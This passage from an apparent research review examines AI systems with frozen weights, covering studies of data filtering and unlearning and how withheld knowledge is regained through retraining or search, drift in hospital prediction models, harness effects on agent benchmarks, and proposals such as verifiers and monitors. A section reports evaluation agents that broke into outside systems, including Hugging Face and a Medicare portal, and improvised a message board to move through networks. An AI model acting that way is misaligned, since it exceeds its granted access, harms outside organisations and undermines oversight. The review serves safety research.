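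The 3D scene involved both kinds of learning. A model trained on a great deal of code would be able to convert coordinates. Its training couldn't have covered which group the checker required each part to be in, because that was a convention of this task. The agent had to discover the convention, and it stored it in the skill. Even so, what it learned was what counted as success, not what effects an action has.

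Human-curated skills may include facts that an agent can't discover in a few trials. They did better than skills from Skill∞ in cybersecurity (68.6 against 51.4 percent), natural science (67.1 against 57.1) and finance (37.8 against 26.7). With skills from Skill∞, the agent did no better in cybersecurity than with none, and slightly worse in finance. But these comparisons rest on 7, 14 and 9 tasks, and the curated skills may instead have contained better procedures. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to know which facts a model lacks at the start, for instance by withholding some on purpose.

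## Experiments that withhold knowledge from a model

Researchers can test whether a gap in a model's knowledge limits what it can do by creating the gap on purpose. If a language model that had never read about levers controlled a robot and used a bar to open a stuck drawer, it must have worked out the trick or discovered it. Nobody has run that test, but researchers worried about misuse have run similar ones. They keep a dangerous subject, or a harmless stand-in such as medicine, out of a model's training data, then measure how easily the model can acquire it through further training or by looking things up.

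### Filtering and unlearning

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it is trained to predict text. Filtering removes text about a subject before this stage, so the model has little chance to learn it. Unlearning adjusts the weights of a finished model until it does badly on the subject. One common unlearning method, RMU, trains the network so that text about the subject pushes its internal activity toward a random pattern.

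Unlearning takes less compute because it doesn't require training a new model, but the knowledge often comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests from 2024 in which retraining recovered more than 88 percent of what leading methods had supposedly removed. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that about half a million tokens of retraining mostly reversed another unlearning method. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports the view that such methods mainly obscure knowledge. Filtered models therefore give a cleaner test, because an unlearned model that later succeeds at something may have regained access to knowledge that was still in its weights.

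### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For all but one model, they removed documents on areas of biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, and in some versions a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The strictest filter skipped this review and removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 percent from a shorter final stage.

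The researchers tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right on the standard multiple-choice version, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version, in which the model never sees the choices side by side. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

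The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. O'Brien reports in a summary that their performance could improve but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's level either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a subject.

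Retraining did help the filtered model somewhat, so Casper's statement in a University of Oxford announcement that it "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training, is too strong. Other researchers found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

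### How much retraining closes the gap

Studies from 2026 found that filtering training data removes more knowledge from larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) withheld medicine from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents, because models can learn from stray phrases, as GPT-2, an early language model, did when it picked up basic French from English documents. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth after document filtering.

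Roland and colleagues saw the gap widen as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects. But the filter has to find the right documents. When half the training data had no labels, the filtered model predicted text on the withheld subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training.

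The studies disagree more about how long the gap lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The effect again grew with model size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. Yet retraining the filtered models on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing.

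Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. However, that covers only the retraining run that, by O'Brien's account, left the model well below the unfiltered one, and it assumes that someone already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues say the dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models closed with much less training. Their filtered one-billion-parameter model needed only 0.1 million tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 305 million tokens.

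The studies measured different things, which probably explains much of this. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a book, far too little to teach medicine but enough to show a model how medical articles are written. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it had little advantage in that style. Answering questions requires particular facts, which take longer to learn. Rathi and Radford also measured text prediction, and found document filtering only 1.5 times as hard to undo as unlearning, though token filtering was up to 13 times as hard. The subjects and the amounts of training differed too, so the choice of measure may not explain everything.

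A developer can also make the gap harder to close by training the model to do worse on the withheld subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The amount of retraining needed to close the gap rose about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, while the model got only slightly worse on other text. That is still only about 0.01 percent of the text used in the original training.

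All this retraining changes the weights. An agent with frozen weights can still read, however, and reading turns out to fill many gaps.

### Looking up missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with access to the abstract.

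Agents that can search can find the passage themselves. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made models unlearn facts and then gave them tools such as web search. The table shows how much of the correct answers the models reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Facts removed | Before unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools |
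|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of copyrighted books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Facts about public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

For public figures, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without tools and close to the original with tools (74.6). Chen and colleagues then rewarded the model for declining to answer and penalised it for searching for the removed facts, which lowered its score to 47.5. This trains the model to avoid the subject, so the limit depends more on its behaviour than on what it can find out.

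Lacking facts can even help a model when it can look them up. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained not to recall facts, giving both the same Wikipedia search tool. On one set of questions, the models trained not to recall facts scored 44.9, compared with 38.2 for the ordinary models. They also searched more often (56 percent versus 41 percent) and gave fewer unsupported answers.

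Lacking a fact therefore does little to limit an agent that can look it up in a written source. The workshop robot wouldn't need to have learned about levers in training if it could search for "how to open a stuck drawer".

### Combining facts

Finding a fact is often easier than using it. Someone who has never studied engineering can look up the strength of steel or the weight of a lorry and still be unable to design a bridge. The open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance* don't test the ability to use facts in this way, because the researchers chose questions that a nonexpert could answer trivially from the abstract.

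Filters may not remove the skill at all. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects text *about* medicine, though ideally they would remove the text that makes a model better *at* medicine. Some of that text may never mention the subject. If skill at combining facts comes from text on many subjects, a filter for one subject will leave most of the skill in place, and a search tool can then supply what is missing. But if the skill comes mainly from the withheld text, a few retrieved pages may not be enough.

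Commenters on O'Brien's summary went further and argued that a capable model could rebuild a missing subject from general physics and chemistry. On this view, the withheld knowledge is a composed affordance, and a developer could block it only by damaging the model's general reasoning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently didn't rebuild much when answering single questions, but stronger models with hours to reason might.

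Programming is a safe way to study this, because researchers can pair a model with a language that was absent from its training data. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* describes testing models of this kind on problems in Python, a language invented decades later, with a few Python functions in the prompt as examples. In one problem, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and correctly wrote the decoder. This is impressive for a model that had never read about modern computers, although the decoder is the encoder's formula with one plus sign changed to a minus. The researchers also gave each model 100 attempts at a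 problem and counted it as solved if at least one was right.

*Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes a longer project that went less smoothly, an attempt to revive the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, with help from language models. The program is written in IPL-V, a dead language with almost no examples online. The models inferred its rules mainly from an interpreter that the human programmer had written. Where the interpreter had bugs, they sometimes learned the wrong rules and repeated them in later suggestions. The models could, in a sense, look up each rule, but they couldn't reliably identify which ones to build on, so the programmer had to keep track of what was established and what was only inferred.

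Even correct documents may not help a model if they arrive late in its reasoning. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models use search results less well after a long stretch of reasoning. The experimenters inserted the correct documents into the search results so that a bad search couldn't cause a wrong answer.

These cases make it plausible that missing facts and missing skill are different problems, but no experiment has cleanly separated the two. To do that, researchers would have to withhold a subject from a model, then give it every relevant fact and see whether it could carry out a long task that depends on combining them. Most existing studies use models with under 7 billion parameters that answer questions or predict text. The *Deep Ignorance* models weren't trained as chatbots or agents and weren't competitive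 with other models of their size. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could search only for facts that somebody had already written down. None of the filtering studies let a model run experiments and keep notes for days, as agents that write their own skills can.

The trend with size could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples a filter misses, or from a few examples it finds by searching.

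### Learning after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that filtering training data will become much less useful if agents keep what they learn. Today a model can look up withheld information, but it can take in and combine only a limited amount in one session. An agent that learns on the job could learn the whole subject over time. A malicious user could feed it the material piece by piece, which would be harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for retraining. Proposals to build models taught only science face the same problem, because such a model may learn after release what was left out of its training.

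People disagree about how far such learning could go without changing the weights. The same essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who says that language models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas when nothing similar was in their training. He therefore thinks it is hopeless to expect a model to work with whole new fields that exist only in its prompt. If he is right, notes should supply facts much more easily than expertise. The small experiments with Python and IPL-V are too limited to settle this prediction.

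The essay also suggests that developers could restore some of the protection by having the agent store what it learns as readable text, which is much easier to inspect than changes to weights. They could then use a filter throughout the agent's working life to check what it has kept, as well as what it was shown.

How well this works will depend on what the notes contain. *Position* (2026), an essay on how alignment methods could serve censors, says that keyword filters can easily remove specific facts, but removing abstract concepts takes a more sophisticated, model-based filter. A keyword filter could easily find the robot's note that a bar in the handle opens a stuck drawer. It would have more trouble with fifty notes about bars, hinges and jar lids that together convey how levers work. Deleting a note may also leave its effects in place. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*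 (2026) says that removal must extend to logs, summaries, caches and the effects of tools. If the robot had already turned its note into a drawer-opening script, the script would still run after the note was deleted.

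## What deployed systems with fixed parameters have done

Hospitals run models that predict which patients will get worse, and the parameters of these models often stay fixed after approval. AI companies release language models whose weights stay fixed while people keep changing the harness, the tools and the amount of computing time. Neither is a frozen action model in the strict sense. A hospital model usually predicts what will happen to a patient rather than what each treatment would do, and an agent with fixed weights can still read and keep notes. But both have to work in surroundings that change partly because of them.

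### Predictions that change what they predict

If a hospital model warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors may give extra care and save the patient. The prediction then turns out wrong because the doctors acted on it, and the hospital's records now include a patient who had the danger signs but survived.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

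Most theory in machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ measures the error. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on D(θ), so retraining it on data from its own use would return the same model.

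We can adapt one of the paper's examples to a hospital. Suppose a group of patients has a 70 percent risk of dying under ordinary care. For each point of predicted risk above 50, doctors give enough extra care to lower the true risk by half a point. A model trained on old records predicts 70 percent, the doctors give extra care, and 60 percent die. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it predicts 60 percent, the doctors give less care, and 65 percent die. With more rounds of retraining, the prediction and the death rate both settle at about 63 percent.

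In this example, the frozen model is always wrong by 10 points and the retrained model ends up exactly right, yet fewer patients die with the frozen model. An action model could avoid this conflict between accuracy and survival by predicting the risk with and without extra care.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data distribution changes only a little when the deployed model's parameters do. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. They also assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. Under that assumption, a frozen model faces only one shift, when people begin to act on it. An agent that keeps building things breaks this assumption, because what it has already built changes the situations it meets later.

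### Fixed models in hospitals

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the size of such effects in a simulation of intensive care. They used the records of 130,000 admissions at two American health systems to simulate doctors acting on a model's warnings, varying how often the doctors complied and how well the treatment worked. They set the models to catch 90 percent of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured specificity, the share of other patients that a model correctly leaves unflagged.

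A model for predicting death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after one round of retraining. A new model for predicting death lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity if the hospital had already been acting on a model for kidney injury. When the death and kidney injury models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

The first two losses came from training on altered records, not from keeping a model fixed. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models trained on the new data did worse than the original in each scenario. If the records omit the effect of a warning on a patient's care, a retrained model learns to underestimate the risk that the danger signs indicate. The workshop robot had the same problem when it had no fluent for a wedged bar. Vaid and colleagues found no updating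 method that worked in every case, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was in use.

The third result is closer to the problem of a frozen model, because a model can lose accuracy when another system changes the patients it is used on. How much accuracy it loses depends on how doctors respond and how well treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance.

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. They applied its original coefficients to 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. Their main analysis covered the tenth of patients with the highest scores. The share of these patients who went into hospital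 or died fell from 18.3 percent at the start of the period to 14.3 percent at the end. They estimate that this change came with about 18,000 more false alarms.

Most of this fall occurred because hospital stays and deaths became rarer, not because the frozen model got worse. They dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 percent of all patients, while the algorithm still flagged one patient in ten. It caught about 48 percent of the cases in both the first year and the last. Had that percentage stayed constant, the drop in cases alone would have lowered the share of flagged patients who were hospitalized or died from 18.3 to about 14.4 percent. Retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted most didn't reduce the drift, which also fits this explanation. The algorithm did get worse in one respect, since its risk estimates for the highest-risk patients no longer matched their outcomes.

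Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the agency didn't deploy this version of the algorithm until January 2019, so the stable years were mostly before anyone acted on its scores. The later years mix any effect of its use with the pandemic's effects on office visits, telehealth and hospital admissions. The study therefore measures how well a fixed model performs as conditions change, but not how much the model's own use changed those conditions.

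Other fixed models have kept performing well over shorter periods. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) followed a hospital model for a year. The pandemic had lowered admission rates, but this didn't significantly affect the model's performance. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reports that a model predicting how long operations will take showed no measurable decline over ten months. Its average error stayed at roughly half that of the hospital's schedule. A year may be too short for slow changes to appear, but these results are evidence against the idea that a fixed model soon becomes useless wherever people act on it.

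### What a better harness adds

Hospital models only make predictions, but a language-model agent can use new tools as soon as someone provides them. Evaluators have measured how much better the same released model performs when people improve its harness.

According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that some improvements made after training helped as much as using 10 to 100 times more computation in training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the strongest models in a minimal harness with the best agents built by outside developers, on the software problems in SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. It has narrowed since then, but AISI can't tell whether harnesses matter less now or the benchmark has become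 too easy.

One of the largest recent gains came on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The table gives success rates from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard. CORE-Agent is the team's own harness, and Claude Code is a commercial harness from Anthropic, which also makes the models.

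| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score, to 78 percent, with a different harness and the same weights. It also cost less to run, at about $87 compared with $150 to $170, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The team later raised the score to 95 percent by correcting grading errors unrelated to the harness. Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance, but Opus 4.1 lost only 4, which could be chance.

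Other comparisons found much less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones. When METR resampled its results, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7 percent of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex, OpenAI's harness, in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

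Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that, on a checked version of SWE-bench, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

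These results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from a few basics, such as a command line, a way to edit files and a loop that lets the agent see what its last action did. METR's harnesses already had such a loop, so the commercial ones had less to add. A harness can also make a model perform worse. The CORE-Bench team suspects that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found, in data on 18 models, that changing the harness on one benchmark improved some models' results and worsened others'. In the most favourable cases, the right harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

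A test score at release is therefore a poor guide to the most a model with frozen weights can do. These improvements are weaker evidence about frozen action models, because a command line or a file editor gives the agent actions whose effects the weights already represent, so what it does with them is mostly a composed affordance. The improvements were also made by people rather than by the agents, although experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine show that agents can rewrite their own harnesses.

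Agents can also load procedures shared by other people. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in their snapshot for SkillsBench. The count measures the supply of skills more than the ability of agents, since their experiments showed that not all skills help.

### What more computing time adds

An agent with frozen weights can also do more if it has longer to work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens agents could use on each task. On short cybersecurity problems, AISI estimated the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, that length rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14.

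A small token budget limits models most on long tasks. AISI's simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer who tested with a smaller budget would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

Extra computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. Running code gives an agent new evidence that longer reasoning alone doesn't.

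### Why the causes are hard to separate

Measurements on released models often reflect several changes at once. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 percent of tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To use that many tokens, the agents needed a harness tool that compressed the record of their earlier work, and AISI says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores also rose significantly when a February 2026 upgrade changed the harness, the test environments and the token limits together.

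Companies have a commercial reason to change models and harnesses together. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic could train its models inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to suit the models. They can't show that this has happened, though the CORE-Bench team also suggests it as one explanation for Opus 4.5's jump. If so, part of the apparent gain from the harness came from training the model to use it before the weights were frozen.

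Everyday use also provides no control group. To measure what an agent loses by being frozen, one would give two copies of it the same jobs for several months, letting one keep its notes, skills and new tools and resetting the other each day. Companies that replace a model and its harness every few months don't produce this comparison. The hospital records have a similar gap, since they can't show how the Veterans Health Administration would have fared during the pandemic without the algorithm.

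### Agents that gained access they had not been given

Some field evidence comes from agents doing things nobody had planned. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

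Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents also reached other outside systems. They had improvised a message board and used it to move through the network. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents going on the internet without permission.

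According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the hack for months.

The message board is a good example of an agent's creation that makes new actions possible. If OpenAI had frozen the weights before the evaluation, as developers usually do, the agents needed no new training to make or use the board. They probably also needed no new knowledge of what their actions do, since any language model is familiar with posting and reading messages. In that case the board was a composed affordance for the agents. The developers, rather than the agents, had an incomplete picture of what the agents could do, and freezing the agents'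 action model would not complete it.

These cases show that agents sometimes exceed their limits, but not how often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports, including Anthropic's own documents about recent models, which supplied 21 of the incidents. METR warns that companies may have kept much worse incidents to themselves or failed to notice them. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many times agents ran under similar conditions and stayed within their limits.

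## Proposals to freeze models for safety

Several proposals would make AI systems safer by keeping part of them fixed. The fixed part may be a network's weights, the range of subjects it learned about, a separate model that checks an agent's plans, or the approved version of a medical device. Hardly any would freeze an action model in the strict sense, so most leave agents some way to exploit what they create.

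### Testing a fixed object

AI companies usually freeze a model's weights before they test and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains the benefit with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators check whether CodeBot refuses to write malware and how much it can help someone exploit known security flaws. Because the weights stay the same, users get the network that the evaluators tested, and the results remain valid until the company releases a new version.

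If CodeBot instead kept learning from its users, the results would gradually go out of date. It might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who had good reasons to discuss them. It might also refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal are often right, and a network that learned to satisfy them would learn to give in. Ordinary learning could even erase the network's safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

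Freezing a model keeps a test result true of the network, but it doesn't limit what the whole system can do. People or agents can still add tools, so the freeze doesn't limit composed affordances. The CORE-Bench results showed that a test in one harness can badly underestimate what the same weights can do in another. The freeze also doesn't limit unmodelled affordances if the agent can write down what it discovers and read it later.

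A strong argument for the cycle is that fixed weights make it easier to find out why an agent's behavior changed. If someone discovers a weakness, others can reproduce it. If performance jumps in a new harness, developers can rerun the old tests and attribute the jump to the harness, which they couldn't do if the weights had also changed every day.

### Learning after release

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says developers would lose what it calls a last-mover advantage if agents kept learning during deployment. Safety training currently comes last, so no later training can undo it. The essay credits Samuel Knoche with an earlier warning that continual learning would break the "frozen weights assumption".

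One worry is that jobs reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may become more manipulative. An agent that learned from similar work could change in similar ways, without developers carefully selecting the examples as they do during training. Another worry is that an agent might notice a conflict between two of its goals, such as helpfulness and honesty, decide that one outranks the other, and save that conclusion to memory. If many copies share the memory, they would all inherit the conclusion.

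These arguments are mostly analogies, but they don't all depend on changing weights, since an agent with frozen weights can still save a conclusion in a text file. Memory also makes testing harder. Evaluators can run a new model through thousands of invented scenarios, but an agent that has worked for months will have a long record in which earlier events led to later ones. Evaluators could invent a record of the same length, but according to the essay, they probably couldn't reproduce those chains of events before release.

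The Initiative sets memory aside, while the essay's division is based on how far an agent can move from the version that evaluators tested and whether people can read what has changed. The essay's division is more useful for an agent that creates affordances. A short notes file that someone checks every day is a small risk, even though it changes the agent's action model. A huge memory that nobody can read could be dangerous even if the weights never change.

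### Limiting what a model has learned

A second group of proposals limits what a model learns. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that would learn only mathematics and computer science. Its only action would be to submit statements and proofs to a proof-checking program, which would add the correct ones to a library. The AI would know little about people or the outside world, and would therefore have little ability to seek power in it.

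This system would constantly create composed affordances, because each theorem in the library makes further proofs easier. These are harmless as long as they can only be used within the library. But a system that has studied computer science might find a flaw in the proof checker or the machine that runs it, which could let it act outside the library. The proposal is still stronger than filtering training data alone. Models trained on filtered data recovered much of the missing knowledge when they could look it up, whereas this AI couldn't search for anything, and its limited knowledge would make it harder to get around the limits on its actions.

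*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses AI systems limited to one task, such as driving a car or running a robotic laboratory for drug discovery. Developers could train such a system on a narrow dataset or distil it from a more general system, and restrict its actions to its own field. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances together, so removing any one of them prevents most ways of losing control. "Affordances" here means all the actions open to a system, so a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, has none.

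A short list of permissions may still allow many actions. Permission to run code covers every program the agent can write. *Superintelligent Agents* makes a similar point about the internet, through which the head of an organisation could do the whole job, although it may seem like a narrow channel. Even an AI in a sealed computer can affect the world through the people who read its output. Task limits are therefore most convincing for machines whose basic actions are few and have short-range effects, such as the laboratory robot, which would still be moving test tubes even if it combined its movements in unexpected ways.

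A more radical proposal, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, is to extract the world model from an advanced AI and discard the parts that choose actions. Researchers could then study the model as an oracle, a source of answers. Without anything to direct it, the model would be "stuck at the capability level at which we extracted it".

The post *Research Agenda* proposes building such a model directly, by having a program compress a large and varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a human-readable language such as Python. The shortest description would state each general regularity only once, so it should have a clear structure that researchers could study like a very large piece of software. The post acknowledges that this approach could still be unsafe, because a model good enough to be useful might contain simulated agents, and the process that produces it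 might develop goals of its own.

An extracted model's predictions stay at the same level, but what people and programs can do with the model can still improve. If the model contains nothing about levers, it will give wrong answers about wedged bars until someone adds new data. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. A program with a fixed copy of the rules can play better as it searches further ahead. Similarly, a search program connected to a frozen world model could keep finding new composed affordances. *World-Model Interpretability* suggests writing such a program or training a new agent on the extracted model, and adds that the designers could probably include a way to improve the model too.

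An oracle's main advantage is that people can check its answers before acting on them. That advantage disappears if a program carries out the answers automatically. *Superintelligent Agents* warns that anyone could turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, doing what it says, and reporting the result back to it.

### Proofs about a fixed model

Other proposals leave the agent free to learn but check its plans against a separate model. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

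- a world model, which describes what the AI's outputs would do
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a verifier, which tries to prove that a plan satisfies the specification in the world model, or to put a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The agent can carry out a plan only if the verifier approves it. The agent may be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about its plan. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the world model to improve, but each proof applies only to the version used in it. Their definition requires that version to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

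An unmodelled affordance violates this requirement. If the world model omits the fact that a hard push on a wedged bar can snap the drawer's handle, the verifier can produce a valid proof that the push is safe, and the handle will still break. Unlocked affordances don't cause this problem, and composed ones don't either if the model describes their parts correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that passes the proof is safe with probability at least

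(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 95 percent for 50 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. To keep it at 99 percent, the verifier would have to approve about ten steps at a time. One of their recommendations is to approve short plans and then check again.

The formula depends on a reliable value for ε, which is hard to get for an agent that builds things. An engineer might estimate ε from a year of records in the old workshop. But the model is certain to be wrong about the push on the wedged bar, so the true guarantee for that push is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the general problem, writing that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations itself and that designers should assume it will.

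These proposals offer better protection through nondeterminism. The world model predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of just one, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe in all of them. For example, the model might allow that any hard push could break whatever the bar touches. The robot would then have to find a gentler plan, even though nobody had described levers. This avoids the false certainty of Reiter's closed theory, but it makes the robot less competent. If the set includes everything that could conceivably go wrong, the verifier will reject almost every plan.

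The specification can also forbid the agent from leaving the conditions in which the model is known to be accurate. This effectively bans creating unmodelled affordances, and it works only if the model can represent the limits of its own accuracy. A rule against "using objects in new ways" is hard to check, unlike a limit on force.

As a further safeguard, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions while the agent works. If the two differ, the system hands control to a simpler backup. A self-driving car can't switch off in traffic, so its backup has to bring it to a safe stop. Monitoring would catch the handle failure, but only after the first handle had broken.

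Critics might object that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying AI would have to reliably carry out complicated plans, which it could do only if accurate models were possible. This answer is good for deliberate harm but weaker for accidents, because an agent can break something without anyone having an accurate model of how. The agent's model might also be more accurate than the verifier's, particularly if the agent keeps learning while the verifier's model stays fixed.

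### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI replaces the formal proof with estimates from a neural network called the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest argument for its safety. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset that separates facts from claims. For example, a blog post that says a bridge is safe enters the dataset as "this person wrote that the bridge is safe", and the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge is safe.

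The Predictor carries nothing over from one question to the next. If people later observe what happened after it gave an answer, they can only add those observations to a larger dataset for a later training run. This freeze is meant to keep the Predictor's answers honest by not rewarding them for their effects, rather than to keep an agent weak. If training favoured predictions that led to good results, the Predictor might learn to give answers that steered events.

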